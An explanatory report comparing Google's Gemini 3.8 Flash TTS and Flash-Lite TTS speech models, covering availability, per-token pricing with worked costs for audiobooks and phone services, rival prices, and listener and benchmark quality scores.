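# Gemini 3.8 Flash TTS and Flash-Lite TTS: price, quality and intended uses

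## What the two models are and how they are offered

Gemini 3.8 Flash TTS and Gemini 3.8 Flash-Lite TTS are text-to-speech (TTS) models, which turn written text into spoken audio. Google released them on 23 September 2026 as part of Gemini, its family of AI models. Both accept the same requests. Flash TTS costs more, and Google sells it for acted and long-form work such as audiobooks. Google aims Flash-Lite TTS at generating speech in bulk and at voice assistants.

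### Requests and tokens

Developers use both models through an API (application programming interface), a fixed way for one program to request something from another, here over the internet. The developer's program sends a short structured message, and Google's servers return a sound file of the speech. In an example from Google's developer guide, *Text-to-speech generation (TTS)*, the message specifies the model, the sentence "Have a wonderful day!", a "cheerful and friendly" delivery and Kore, one of the ready-made voices.

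Google measures both text and audio in tokens. A text token is often a short word or part of a longer one, and 100 text tokens are about 60 to 80 English words. One second of audio is always 25 tokens, so a slow reading of a text uses more tokens than a fast one.

Google charges by the token, and tokens also limit the length of a recording. *Speech generation*, Google DeepMind's product page, lists limits of 8K tokens of text input and 64K tokens of audio output for both models. At 25 tokens a second, 64K tokens is about 43 minutes of audio. 8K tokens of English text is roughly 5,000 to 6,000 words, which a narrator at an ordinary pace reads in 33 to 40 minutes. One request can therefore cover a long chapter but not a whole novel.

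### The release

*Gemini 3.8 text-to-speech says hello* (Rechis and Cowen, 2026) announced the models on Google's blog and described them as the company's most expressive audio models yet. The Gemini API release notes (Google, 2026) list both under 22 September, the day before the post. They describe Flash TTS as the "flagship creative" model, for studio-quality voices, nuanced acting, regional dialects and long recordings that stay consistent, and Flash-Lite TTS as the model for high-volume production and "real-time voice agent cascades". A voice agent cascade is a talking assistant that runs speech recognition, a language model that writes the reply, and text-to-speech in sequence.

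Constantin (2026), in *Google's new Gemini TTS models can clone a voice from 30 seconds*, assigns games, audiobooks and podcasts to Flash TTS, and dubbing and voice agents to Flash-Lite TTS. Google DeepMind instead lists podcasts under Flash-Lite, so the division isn't sharp even in Google's own account. Constantin also reports that both models support audio lasting hours. Given the limit of about 43 minutes per request, a developer would have to join the output of several requests to produce audio that long.

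Much of what was new in September applies to both models. A script can include directions for each line, such as cues for a laugh or a sigh, and can be written for two speakers. Customers can choose from more than 2,000 ready-made voices or copy a real person's voice from a 30-second recording, which Google calls voice replication. The owner of the voice must also record a statement of consent, and Google's system checks that both recordings have the same speaker before it creates the copy. Constantin describes replication as a feature of Flash TTS, but Google lists it for both models in the developer guide.

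Google DeepMind lists voice design, which creates a new voice from a written description, only for Flash TTS, but the developer guide lists it for both models. Probably, Flash TTS creates the voice and either model can then speak with it. Google added voice remixing, which alters an existing voice, on 4 November, and it works this way.

The models differ more clearly in language coverage. Flash TTS supports 130 languages and Flash-Lite TTS supports 101, according to 杨's report *谷歌将文本转语音并入Gemini模型家族* for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. The languages that Google lists for Flash TTS but not for the cheaper Flash-Lite TTS include Thai, Swahili, Burmese and Swedish, which each have many millions of speakers.

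### The model that came before

Google's previous speech model, Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS, dates from 15 April 2026. It supports more than 70 languages and "audio tags", short commands placed in the text to change the mood or pace (Meshram and Gubin, *Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS*, 2026). Tagging a long text by hand is slow, and Google Cloud suggested having a second Gemini model insert the tags first.

The new models also allow about four times as much output in one request as the older model. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS (text-to-speech) preview* lists the older model's output limit as 16,384 tokens, or just under 11 minutes of audio.

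Google names only Flash-Lite TTS as the replacement for Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS. The default choice for existing customers is therefore the cheaper of the two new models, and they have to choose to pay more for Flash TTS.

The earliest Google could shut down the old model, Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS, was 17 November 2026, but it does not seem to have done so yet. The developer guide still listed the model as supported on 27 October. Releasebot, a site that gathers software companies' update notes, shows no shutdown of the model in Google's entries from that day to 3 December (*Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, 2026).

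Google can keep a model running for months after its "earliest" shutdown date. In December 2025, Google's *Gemini deprecations* listed June 2026 as the earliest shutdown date for the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash. Google kept serving that model until 1 December 2026, when it began automatically sending requests for it to a newer model.

It would be risky for users of Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS to wait for Google to redirect their requests to the 3.8 models. The old model took stage directions from the text itself, whereas the 3.8 models treat the text as a word-for-word transcript. If Google redirected old requests unchanged, listeners might hear some of the directions read aloud.

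### Where customers can use the models

| Place | What it is | Flash TTS | Flash-Lite TTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini API | Google's main service for developers | Yes | Yes |
| Google AI Studio | A website for trying models and building with them | Yes | Yes |
| Google Cloud | Google's service for businesses | Yes, as a preview | Yes, as a preview |
| Gemini Notebook | A research assistant | Yes | Not announced |
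| Google Vids | A video maker for work | Not announced | Yes |

The last two rows concern people who never use an API. *Gemini can now clone your voice and perform scripts like an actor* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that Google put Flash TTS into Gemini Notebook and Flash-Lite TTS into Google Vids, so the company has chosen the model for users of those products. It also reports that Google blocks voice replication in AI Studio in several places, including the UK, the European Economic Area, India, Texas and Illinois.

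The models became available on Google Cloud slightly later than elsewhere. At the launch, 杨 reported that support for business customers would follow. Blanco (2026) writes in *Gemini TTS 3.8*, an article for the hosting company Donweb, that both models entered preview on 28 September.

A business such as a bank or hospital might prefer Google Cloud if it has rules about where its data may go. For the earlier 2.5 speech models, Google Cloud's *Gemini-TTS* offers a choice of regions and keeps processing inside the region where the customer makes the request.

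### General availability and preview

Both models are in "general availability" on the Gemini API, according to Google's release notes and Google DeepMind's product page, but they were in "Preview" on Google Cloud when Blanco checked the documentation in early October. General availability means that Google considers a model stable and ready for production. Customers can also use a preview model, but Google may still change it or withdraw it at short notice.

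Both labels can be correct, because the Gemini API and Google Cloud are separate services with separate schedules. A similar difference confused a customer, who asked on Google's developer forum about the *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date*. Google had announced no shutdown date for that model on the Gemini API, while Google Cloud listed its retirement for 20 October 2026.

For customers, preview and stable models differ mainly in how much warning to expect before a shutdown. A respondent in the same forum's thread *Gemini 3 Flash Preview support lifecycle* wrote that Google announces the end of a preview model at least two weeks ahead, and recommended stable models for business use. But Google gave only 11 days' notice for Gemini 3 Pro Preview, announcing its end in the release notes on 26 February 2026 and shutting it down on 9 March. By contrast, the stable Gemini 2.5 models each had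 an earliest shutdown date about a year after release.

That year now looks less dependable. Google made Gemini 3.7 Flash, a language model, generally available on 13 August 2026 and deprecated it eight weeks later, on 8 October. It redirected all requests to Gemini 3.8 Flash, so programs kept working but with a different model. Nothing suggests that Google plans this for the speech models. If it did happen, though, the narrator could change halfway through a publisher's series of audiobooks, so it seems unwise to treat general availability as a promise that a voice will stay the same.

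A developer who uses the Gemini API can treat both models as finished products. A company that buys through Google Cloud should check their current release status in Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) before it relies on either one for a telephone line or a publishing schedule.

### Recitation and conversation

Google also sells synthetic speech through a separate product, the Live API. Flash TTS and Flash-Lite TTS accept only text and produce only audio, reading the customer's words aloud. Models on the Live API generate their own spoken replies to a person in one continuous session, and they can take video as well as audio input. Google recommends the TTS models where the exact wording matters, as in a podcast or an audiobook, and the Live API for open-ended conversation.

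A developer can build a talking assistant with either Flash-Lite TTS or the Live API. In a cascade, a speech recognition model such as Google's Gemini 3.5 Transcribe turns the caller's words into text, a language model writes a reply, and Flash-Lite TTS reads it out. Because the reply is plain text before it becomes speech, the developer's program can check, store or replace it before the caller hears anything. This is useful for a pharmacy that wants its dosage instructions read word for word. With the Live API, a single model takes in the caller's speech and produces a spoken reply, so the developer has no finished script to approve.

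The choice of voices is another reason to prefer a cascade, but it is becoming a weaker one. Google released Gemini 4 Live, its newest conversational model, on 2 December 2026. According to Releasebot, it can use the extended library of more than 2,000 ready-made voices, and customers in Google's highest usage tier can give it a replicated voice. It does not accept designed voices. A games studio that designed a dragon's voice with Flash TTS could not use it in Gemini 4 Live, and would need a cascade for the dragon to talk with players.

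## What each model costs

Google charges separately for the text that a customer sends and the audio that comes back, and audio makes up nearly all of the bill. Flash TTS costs half as much again as Flash-Lite TTS per second of audio, and the prices of both will double on 1 January 2027. Google Cloud's *Text-to-Speech pricing* lists these rates in US dollars:

| Price per million tokens | Through 31 December 2026 | From 1 January 2027 |
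|---|---|---|
| Flash TTS, audio output | $9.00 | $18.00 |
| Flash-Lite TTS, audio output | $6.00 | $12.00 |
| Either model, text input | $0.50 | $1.00 |

The lower prices are introductory and the higher ones are standard. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Pricing* uses those terms for the language model Gemini 3.8 Flash, whose prices double on the same day.

The increase will probably go ahead. Google also announced that the price of Gemini 4 Carbon, a reasoning model, would double on 1 December 2026, and Google's *Gemini Developer API pricing* now shows only the higher price.

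The January increase is larger than the price gap between the two models. At its standard price of $12, Flash-Lite TTS will cost a third more than Flash TTS does at its introductory price of $9. A publisher with a finished manuscript would therefore pay less to have Flash TTS read it in December than to have Flash-Lite TTS read it in January. A company that bases next year's budget on the bill from a December trial of Flash-Lite TTS will set aside only half of what it needs.

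### The price of an hour of speech

At 25 tokens a second, the 3,600 seconds in an hour come to 90,000 audio tokens, or 0.09 million. Multiplying by the prices per million gives:

- Flash TTS: 0.09 × $9 = $0.81 an hour, then 0.09 × $18 = $1.62.
- Flash-Lite TTS: 0.09 × $6 = $0.54 an hour, then 0.09 × $12 = $1.08.

The input text adds about a cent to the cost of an hour of speech. A narrator at an ordinary pace reads about 15 characters of English a second, including spaces, or 54,000 an hour. A token is roughly four characters, according to *Gemini API Pricing* (2026), a guide for developers by the software company Puter, so an hour of speech needs about 13,500 text tokens. These cost 0.7 cents now and will cost 1.4 cents from January.

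Text costs the same with both models, so including it narrows the percentage gap between them very slightly. With text included, an hour of audio costs 81.7 cents with Flash TTS and 54.7 cents with Flash-Lite TTS, which makes Flash TTS 49% more expensive. That percentage will stay the same in January, when every price doubles.

Text can add more to the cost when a program sends many short requests with long directions. Suppose a phone assistant speaks for five seconds at a time, and its developer attaches the same 200-token description of its speaking style to every reply. An hour of speech then takes 720 requests and 144,000 extra text tokens. If Google bills directions like other text, they add 7 cents an hour at the introductory price and reduce the premium for Flash TTS to about 44%.

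A slow reading that takes 20% longer costs 20% more. Generated silence presumably costs as much as generated speech, so someone making a guided meditation could save money by adding the long pauses afterwards in an audio editor. Rejected takes are also billed, so a producer who generates every line three times and keeps the best one pays three times the hourly price.

### An audiobook and a telephone service

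A 10-hour audiobook is 900,000 audio tokens. At 15 characters a second, its text is 540,000 characters long, or a little under 100,000 words. A telephone service that generates a million minutes of speech uses 1.5 billion audio tokens. These are the costs with text included and no retakes:

| Job | Model | Through 31 December 2026 | From 1 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-hour audiobook | Flash TTS | $8.17 | $16.34 |
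| 10-hour audiobook | Flash-Lite TTS | $5.47 | $10.94 |
| One million minutes of phone speech | Flash TTS | $13,600 | $27,200 |
| One million minutes of phone speech | Flash-Lite TTS | $9,100 | $18,200 |

For the audiobook, Flash TTS costs $2.70 more than Flash-Lite TTS now and will cost $5.40 more from January. Even one hour of an editor's time to check the recording will cost the publisher more than that, so price is hardly a reason to choose Flash-Lite TTS for a single book. Price could be a reason for a company that converts a back catalogue of 50,000 titles, where the difference at the standard price would be $270,000.

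For a million minutes of speech, the telephone service pays $4,500 more for Flash TTS than for Flash-Lite TTS now, and will pay $9,000 more from January. If it generates that much speech every month, the difference at the standard price is $108,000 a year.

Those million minutes include only the assistant's speech. If it talks for half of each call, they cover two million minutes of calls. The operator also has to pay for speech recognition and a language model. On 24 September, Google listed Gemini 3.5 Transcribe Live, its speech recognition model for live audio, at about 0.9 cents a minute, the same as speech from Flash-Lite TTS at the introductory price.

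Speech recognition for the callers' million minutes would therefore add about $9,000. Excluding the language model, the service would cost $18,100 with Flash-Lite TTS and $22,600 with Flash TTS, a difference of 25%, compared with 50% for text-to-speech alone. If the price of recognition stays the same, the difference will be 33% from January.

### The Gemini API: batch prices and free use

The Gemini API and Google Cloud charge the same for an ordinary request. On the Gemini API, though, customers can also pay less for work that can wait or more for work that is urgent. Google listed these prices per million audio tokens on the day after the models' release:

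| Type of request | Flash TTS, 2026 | Flash TTS, from 1 January 2027 | Flash-Lite TTS, 2026 | Flash-Lite TTS, from 1 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | $9.00 | $18.00 | $6.00 | $12.00 |
| Batch or flex | $4.50 | $9.00 | $3.00 | $6.00 |
| Priority | $16.20 | $32.40 | $10.80 | $21.60 |

Batch and flex requests cost half the standard rate for both text and audio. Customers submit batch requests together and collect the results later, while Google handles flex requests when it has spare capacity. Priority requests go ahead of others and cost 1.8 times the standard rate.

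The batch discount is larger than the price gap between the two models. A publisher that can wait pays $4.50 per million tokens for Flash TTS, less than the $6 that Flash-Lite TTS costs for an immediate reply. The 10-hour audiobook costs $4.08 in batch now and will cost $8.17 from January, so a publisher that switches to batch processing at New Year will not pay more than it does now.

A telephone assistant can't use batch processing, because the caller is waiting. Its operator might consider priority processing for busy periods, but at the introductory rate, a priority request to Flash-Lite TTS costs more than an ordinary request to Flash TTS.

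Google Cloud lists no batch price for either model, so a publisher without special requirements about where its data goes has a good reason to use the Gemini API instead. Large customers may be able to negotiate, since Google Cloud offers custom quotes and Google advertises volume discounts for businesses.

The Gemini API has a free tier for Flash TTS and Flash-Lite TTS, but Google Cloud has no free allowance for the Gemini speech models. The free tier covers both text and audio, limits how much a developer can request, and excludes batch and flex processing.

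Google may use customers' content from the free tier to improve its products, but it does not do this with content from paid requests. The free tier is therefore fine for comparing the two models on a published sample chapter, but a poor choice for an unpublished novel or messages to a pharmacy's patients. The Gemini API's general terms still include free use of some models and a 50% batch discount.

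### Older Google voices

Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS, the previous model, costs $20 per million audio tokens, or $1.80 per hour of audio. Switching to Flash-Lite TTS, the replacement Google recommends, saves 70% until the end of December and 40% afterwards, when standard prices apply. Switching to Flash TTS saves 55% until the end of December and 10% afterwards.

Google Cloud charges $10 per million audio tokens for the older Gemini 2.5 Flash TTS, or $0.90 per hour of audio. Both 3.8 models are cheaper now, but from January Flash-Lite TTS will cost 20% more than the 2.5 model and Flash TTS will cost 80% more.

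Google also charges for some text-to-speech models by the character. Chirp 3 HD, the most recent of these, costs $30 per million characters. At 15 characters a second, an hour of speech is 54,000 characters and costs $1.62. From January, an hour of speech from Flash TTS will cost the same, plus a cent for the input text.

The two prices match only at that speaking rate, because Google charges for Chirp 3 HD by the length of the text. An hour of slow, dramatic reading at 12 characters a second would cost $1.30 with Chirp 3 HD and still $1.62 with Flash TTS.

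The language of the text has a larger effect. A Mandarin speaker says only about five characters a second, because each character stands for a syllable. An hour of Mandarin from Chirp 3 HD therefore costs about $0.54, half the standard price of Flash-Lite TTS.

Chirp 3 HD also has a free allowance of a million characters a month, or about 18 hours of English speech, so a small organisation that needs only a few hours of plain narration each month would pay nothing. WaveNet, a much older set of Google voices, costs $4 per million characters, or 22 cents an hour, and the first four million characters each month are free. Flash-Lite TTS is the cheaper of the two new models, but it costs far more than Google's cheapest voices.

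The 3.8 models are cheaper for replicating voices than Instant Custom Voice, an older Google Cloud service that imitates a speaker from a short recording. Instant Custom Voice costs $60 per million characters, or $3.24 an hour. Google lists no extra charge for using a replicated voice with the 3.8 models, so Flash-Lite TTS would cost a third as much, even after January.

### Rival companies

Most rivals' prices are also per character. Artificial Analysis' *Fun-Realtime-TTS* (2026), published in June by a company that compares AI models, has prices for speech models from Alibaba, Inworld and Cartesia. Syftly's *Most natural text-to-speech voice*, from about the same time, has one for ElevenLabs. The table compares them with Google's list prices, including text, at 15 characters a second:

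| Model | Per million characters | Per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Flash-Lite TTS, through 31 December 2026 | $10.13 | $0.55 |
| Flash TTS, through 31 December 2026 | $15.13 | $0.82 |
| Flash-Lite TTS, from 1 January 2027 | $20.25 | $1.09 |
| Alibaba Fun-Realtime-TTS | $27.59 | $1.49 |
| Flash TTS, from 1 January 2027 | $30.25 | $1.63 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS | $33.58 | $1.81 |
| Inworld Realtime TTS 1.5 Max | $35.00 | $1.89 |
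| Cartesia Sonic 3.5 | $39.00 | $2.11 |
| ElevenLabs Eleven v3 | $100.00 | $5.40 |

Both Google models are cheaper than all four rivals until the end of December. From January, Flash TTS will cost slightly more than Alibaba's model, while Flash-Lite TTS will remain cheaper than all four. But the rivals' prices are six months old, and ElevenLabs has since released a newer model, Eleven v4, so a buyer should check current prices before signing a contract.

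Some models are much cheaper than these. Kokoro 82M, a small model hosted by Replicate, costs $0.65 per million characters, the lowest price in Artificial Analysis' *Best Provider Voice Text to Speech (TTS) Models*. That is under 4 cents per hour of speech, about a fifteenth of the introductory price of Flash-Lite TTS.

Artificial Analysis lists lower prices for Google's models than those in the table. In June, its price for Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS was $18.30 per million characters, compared with $33.58 here. Its *Text to Speech Benchmarking Methodology* explains the difference. For models priced by the token, the company uses batch prices and assumes a slightly slower voice, at 825 characters a minute instead of 900.

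At that speed, a million characters take 1,212 minutes to read, which is 1.82 million audio tokens. Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS costs $10 per million audio tokens in batch, so the audio costs $18.18. Text adds about 13 cents, for a total of $18.31. The slower voice alone would raise the price to about $36.60, but the batch discount halves it.

The same method puts Flash TTS at about $8.20 per million characters now and $16.50 from January, and Flash-Lite TTS at $5.50 now and $11.00 from January.

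Batch prices are relevant to a publisher that can wait for its recordings, but misleading for a telephone service, which has to pay the full rate. According to Artificial Analysis's figures, Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS was a third cheaper than Alibaba's model in June at batch prices, but about a fifth more expensive for live speech.

Subscriptions make some of the rivals' prices uncertain too. Where a company sells a monthly plan, Artificial Analysis takes the cheapest one that includes at least a million characters and assumes the customer uses 80% of the allowance. A customer who uses all of it pays a fifth less per character than the published figure, and one who uses only 40% pays twice the published figure. Google charges per token, so its price doesn't depend on how much of an allowance the customer uses. This suits a business whose call volume varies widely from month to month.

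## How much better the dearer model sounds

In most published tests, Flash TTS sounds only slightly better than the cheaper Flash-Lite TTS, and in some languages listeners prefer Flash-Lite. Flash TTS has its clearest advantage in Japanese. But most of the tests use short clips, so they are weak evidence about long narration and acting, the uses Google recommends Flash TTS for.

### Ways to measure speech quality

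Software can check some aspects of speech without a human listener. A common method is to transcribe the audio with speech recognition and count the words that differ from the script. Other programs compare the pitch or sound spectrum with that of human recordings. These checks are quick and cheap, but most predict listeners' opinions poorly. In *TTSDS2*, Minixhofer and colleagues compared 16 automated measures with listeners' scores. Only their own measure had a correlation above 0.5 with those scores for every type of speech they tested, where 1 means the two rankings match exactly.

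An AI model that can process audio can also judge speech. *EmergentTTS-Eval* uses one to test how well systems handle emotions, foreign words, questions and awkward text such as web addresses and formulas, and reports that its judgments agree closely with human preferences.

*RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (Ayllon, Baird and colleagues, 2026), by a team at the voice AI company Hume AI, found AI judges useful for a narrower range of tasks. It compared seven AI judges with human raters. The judges agreed well with people when there was a known right answer, such as whether a voice had read a number correctly. For expressive speech, the average correlation was 0.47, and it fell to 0.25 without the tasks in which the text or instructions gave away the right emotion. An AI judge can therefore catch a misread booking number, but it is a poor guide to which of two models is better at expressive speech.

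Pronunciation tests use human reviewers but depend less on taste. Artificial Analysis has every model read the same sentences in a US English voice. Some contain words whose pronunciation depends on context, such as "wound", and others contain shorthand, email addresses or difficult names. At least three reviewers judge almost every clip without knowing which model produced it. They answer "yes", "no" or "I could not tell" for each difficult word or phrase. A model's score is the share of yes-or-no answers that are "yes".

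Naturalness and acting are matters of opinion. Researchers often ask listeners to rate clips from 1 to 5 and average the ratings, but *Rethinking MUSHRA* (Varadhan, Gulati et al., 2024) reports that these averages fail to separate models of similar quality. Researchers can instead ask listeners to compare clips directly, which takes longer.

In a blind vote, a listener hears two models read the same text, without their names, and picks the better one. Websites known as arenas collect thousands of these votes and convert them into Elo ratings, a system first used in chess. The gap between two models' ratings predicts how often the first will win:

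expected win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^(-gap/400))

Two models with equal ratings should each win half the time. A model with a 100-point lead should win 64% of the time, and one with a 400-point lead should win 91%. Only gaps between ratings in the same arena are meaningful, because the starting point is arbitrary and can differ between arenas.

### The Hume AI scores

Google DeepMind published scores from Hume AI's tests for both new models, Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS and several rivals. Higher is better on every measure:

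| Measure | Flash TTS | Flash-Lite TTS | Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall: reliability and expressiveness | 0.920 | 0.914 | 0.783 | 0.840 (Cartesia Sonic 3.6) |
| Human-like variation | 4.58 | 4.51 | 3.95 | 5.00 (ElevenLabs v3) |
| Two-speaker scenes | 4.14 | 4.10 | 3.60 | 3.85 (ElevenLabs v3) |
| Style tags, one at a time | 4.34 | 4.32 | 4.31 | 4.15 (Inworld TTS-2) |

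In Hume AI's tests, reliability means reading codes, structured data and drug names correctly. Expressiveness means conveying the right emotion, emphasis or sarcasm. A model loses marks for human-like variation if its delivery varies less or more than a person's from one turn to the next. The two-speaker score measures performance on scripted dialogue, and the style-tag score measures how well a model follows a single direction about delivery.

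Flash TTS scores higher than Flash-Lite TTS on all four measures, but always by less than 2%. The previous model, Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS, is much further behind. Switching from it to Flash-Lite TTS raises the overall score by 0.131, and choosing Flash TTS instead adds another 0.006 for a 50% higher price. In two-speaker scenes, the switch to Flash-Lite TTS adds 0.50 points, and Flash TTS another 0.04. On style tags, however, all three Google models score within 0.03 of one another.

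Google DeepMind gives no error margins for these scores. When Ayllon and colleagues tested older models in July, also on five-point scales, they reported standard deviations of 0.02 to 0.04 for the leading models in most categories. The gaps of 0.04 for dialogue and 0.02 for style tags fall within that range, so it seems best to treat both results as ties.

In the July tests, at least three human listeners rated each clip without seeing the model's name. Together they gave about 786,000 ratings to 31 configurations of speech models. Google DeepMind does not say whether Hume AI scored the 3.8 models the same way, or how it combined reliability and expressiveness into one number.

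Ayllon and colleagues argued against any single overall score because a model that is strong in one area is often weak in another. Flash TTS and Flash-Lite TTS could therefore differ in particular areas despite their nearly equal totals of 0.920 and 0.914. For example, Flash TTS might be more expressive and Flash-Lite TTS more reliable, which would matter to a company choosing a voice to read out prescriptions.

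Hume AI also tested voice design and gave scores for Flash TTS but not for Flash-Lite TTS. Flash TTS came first overall in English with 71.4, just ahead of ElevenLabs with 70.8 and Inworld with 69.8. Its lead was much larger for accents, where it scored 60.8 and ElevenLabs scored 45.4. It came last of the three for following a single description of a voice's qualities, with 74.6 against 76.6 for ElevenLabs and 76.3 for Inworld. Flash-Lite TTS can probably speak with a voice that Flash TTS designed, in which case a customer could get the better accents without paying the higher price for every recording.

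### Listener votes in seven languages

Google DeepMind also published Elo ratings from VoiceArena, a site that collects blind votes. The last column applies the Elo formula to the gap between the two new models:

| Language | Flash TTS | Flash-Lite TTS | Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS | Best rival | Expected winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1061 | 1087 | 1051 | 1068 (Cartesia) | Flash-Lite TTS, 54% |
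| Brazilian Portuguese | 1104 | 1134 | 1094 | 1080 (Cartesia) | Flash-Lite TTS, 54% |
| Vietnamese | 1135 | 1156 | 1099 | 1043 (ElevenLabs) | Flash-Lite TTS, 53% |
| Japanese | 1232 | 1152 | 1148 | 1048 (ElevenLabs) | Flash TTS, 61% |
| Arabic | 1204 | 1181 | 1135 | 1020 (ElevenLabs) | Flash TTS, 53% |
| Hindi | 1106 | 1076 | 1086 | 1104 (Cartesia) | Flash TTS, 54% |
| Mexican Spanish | 1152 | 1146 | 1092 | 1089 (Cartesia) | Flash TTS, 51% |

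In English, Flash-Lite TTS leads by 26 points, so listeners should prefer the cheaper model about 54% of the time (1 / (1 + 10^(-26/400)) ≈ 0.54). In Japanese, Flash TTS leads by 80 points, so listeners should prefer it 61% of the time.

Across the seven languages, Flash TTS scores an average of nine points higher than Flash-Lite TTS, which corresponds to a win rate of 51%. That lead comes entirely from Japanese, and Flash-Lite TTS averages three points higher in the other six languages.

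Flash-Lite TTS leads Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS by only four points in Japanese and trails it by ten in Hindi. A company that uses Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS for Hindi should listen carefully before accepting Google's recommended replacement. Flash TTS is weakest in English, where it is only ten points ahead of the older model and slightly behind Cartesia's Sonic 3.6.

Google DeepMind lists neither vote counts nor error margins with the ratings. VoiceArena's *What 44,000 Human Votes Reveal About Where Text-to-Speech Models Actually Fail* (2026) gives some idea of what they might be. It reports a test of nine models in six of the seven languages, held in June, before the release of the 3.8 models. Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS came first and won 86.9% of its comparisons, excluding ties.

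In that test, Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS received 899 votes in English and 1,508 in Japanese, again without ties. For closely matched models, the 95% error margin of an Elo rating is roughly 680 points divided by the square root of the number of votes, which gives about 23 points in English and 18 in Japanese. The margin for the gap between two such ratings is about 1.4 times as large, or 32 points in English and 25 in Japanese.

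If the new models received similar numbers of votes, Flash-Lite TTS's 26-point lead in English could be due to chance. Flash TTS's 80-point lead in Japanese is almost certainly too large for that. The 30-point leads in Brazilian Portuguese and Hindi would be slightly larger than their margins of error, and the Arabic lead would be about equal to its margin. The leads in Vietnamese and Mexican Spanish would be too small to distinguish from chance.

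In June, listeners had no preference in 39.8% of comparisons, and such ties may be even more common between two models from the same family. At June's rate, 100 comparisons in English would produce roughly 32 wins for Flash-Lite TTS, 28 for Flash TTS and 40 ties. In Japanese, Flash TTS would win about 37 and Flash-Lite TTS about 23.

Listeners may also vote against a model that reads well because they dislike the voice chosen for it. Artificial Analysis tries to remove this effect in its Controlled Voice Arena, where every model copies the same recorded speakers.

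### Artificial Analysis's results

When Google released the models, Artificial Analysis ranked Flash TTS first for pronunciation and second in its Provider Voice Arena, where each model speaks in its maker's own voices. These ranks are good evidence that Flash TTS is among the best speech models, but a customer can't use them to choose between the two Google models without knowing how Flash-Lite TTS ranked.

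Neither Google model leads the Provider Voice Arena now. In late November, Artificial Analysis ranked Alibaba's Qwen-Audio-3.1-TTS-Plus first, with a rating of 1349. It named that model, StepFun's StepAudio 3 TTS and Speechify's Simba 3.5 among the best combinations of quality and price.

Older results from the same company show that a higher price does not always buy a voice that listeners prefer. Artificial Analysis' *Speech Arena Leaderboard* from August includes these pairs of models, each from one maker:

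| Dearer model | Cheaper model | Price difference | Elo gap | Dearer model's expected win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inworld Realtime TTS 1.5 Max, 1,196 | Realtime TTS 1.5 Mini, 1,132 | 150% | +64 | 59% |
| MiniMax Speech 2.8 HD, 1,172 | Speech 2.8 Turbo, 1,146 | 67% | +26 | 54% |
| Google Gemini 2.5 Pro, 1,032 | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite TTS, 1,074 | 99% | -42 | 44% |

In the most relevant comparison, between Google's older pair of models, listeners preferred the cheaper one by well over the error margins of 12 and 13 points on the two ratings. So it would not be surprising if English speakers really did like Flash-Lite TTS at least as much as Flash TTS.

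On the August leaderboard, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS was third with a score of 1,212, behind Speechify's Simba 3.2 (1,229) and Alibaba's Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS-Plus (1,227). It was 39 points ahead of ElevenLabs' Eleven v3, which implies a 56% win rate against it.

Google did better in VoiceArena's June test, but that test did not include Speechify's or Alibaba's models. Google DeepMind also left them out of its tables for the 3.8 models. A model that ranks first in those tables has therefore beaten only selected rivals, not including some of the strongest.

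### Who runs the tests

Google has close ties to Hume AI. Alan Cowen, who announced the 3.8 models with Leland Rechis on Google's blog, founded Hume AI in March 2021. He had earlier led a Google team that worked on computers and emotion, according to Contrary Research's *Hume AI*.

Cowen was still Hume AI's chief executive in January 2026, when Google DeepMind signed a licensing agreement with the company and hired him and several of its engineers. eWEEK's *Google Pulls Top Talent From AI Voice Firm Hume AI* (2026) and PYMNTS's *Google Recruits Hume CEO Alan Cowen to Bolster Voice AI Efforts* both credit the story to Wired. AINews' *Google DeepMind Brings Hume AI's Voice Team Into Gemini Development* says about seven engineers moved with Cowen to work on Gemini's voice features. Google's licence is not exclusive, and Hume AI still supplies other AI companies.

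Hume AI also competes in the market it measures, with speech models of its own. The newer of the two on Artificial Analysis's August leaderboard, Octave 2, ranked 49th. In *Introducing Real World VoiceEQ*, the company also offers AI laboratories custom tests and listener data for improving their models.

None of this proves the scores are wrong. Cowen is not one of the July paper's 14 authors, and the raters did not know which model they were hearing. Gemini models also ranked outside the top five for keeping a voice consistent, switching between languages, long recordings and sound quality, though they led in acting, expressiveness and reliability.

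The choice of measure is more suspect, because the overall score that Google DeepMind advertises combines reliability and expressiveness, two of the three areas in which Gemini models already led in July. A score that included long recordings and sound quality might have put rivals closer to Google, or ahead.

This is a bigger problem for comparisons with ElevenLabs or Cartesia than for the choice between Flash TTS and Flash-Lite TTS. Google makes both models and charges more for Flash TTS, so it has no obvious reason to understate the difference between them.

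VoiceArena is harder to judge. It publishes detailed counts of wins, losses and ties, but its June report does not name the site's owner.

Artificial Analysis seems the most independent of the three. It says it takes no payment from model makers for a listing or a good result. It also publishes 95% error margins and gets most of its ratings from a paid panel of native speakers of each language. Model makers have some influence because they can request particular voices.

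### Long narration, hard words and acting

Google recommends Flash TTS for long recordings and acted speech, and short clips test some of the necessary skills much better than others.

One sentence is enough to test whether a model can pronounce a drug name or read out a booking code. Pronunciation mistakes also affect listeners' votes. In VoiceArena's June test, a model won only 5.1% of the comparisons in which a listener marked its speech as severely mispronounced. But Artificial Analysis's pronunciation test uses only a US English voice, so first place there is of little use to a publisher of Japanese or Arabic books.

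Listeners can't tell from a short clip whether a narrator's voice will gradually change, speed up or lose energy over a whole chapter. VoiceArena's listeners compare single sentences, and members of the public can vote on Artificial Analysis' *Speech Arena* after hearing three seconds of each clip.

Hume AI tests longer passages, and Ayllon and colleagues found that a model that produces good short clips does not necessarily produce good long recordings. In July, Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS scored highest for acting but was not in the top five for long recordings. Kokoro 82M, the small model that costs less than four cents an hour, ranked first for long recordings.

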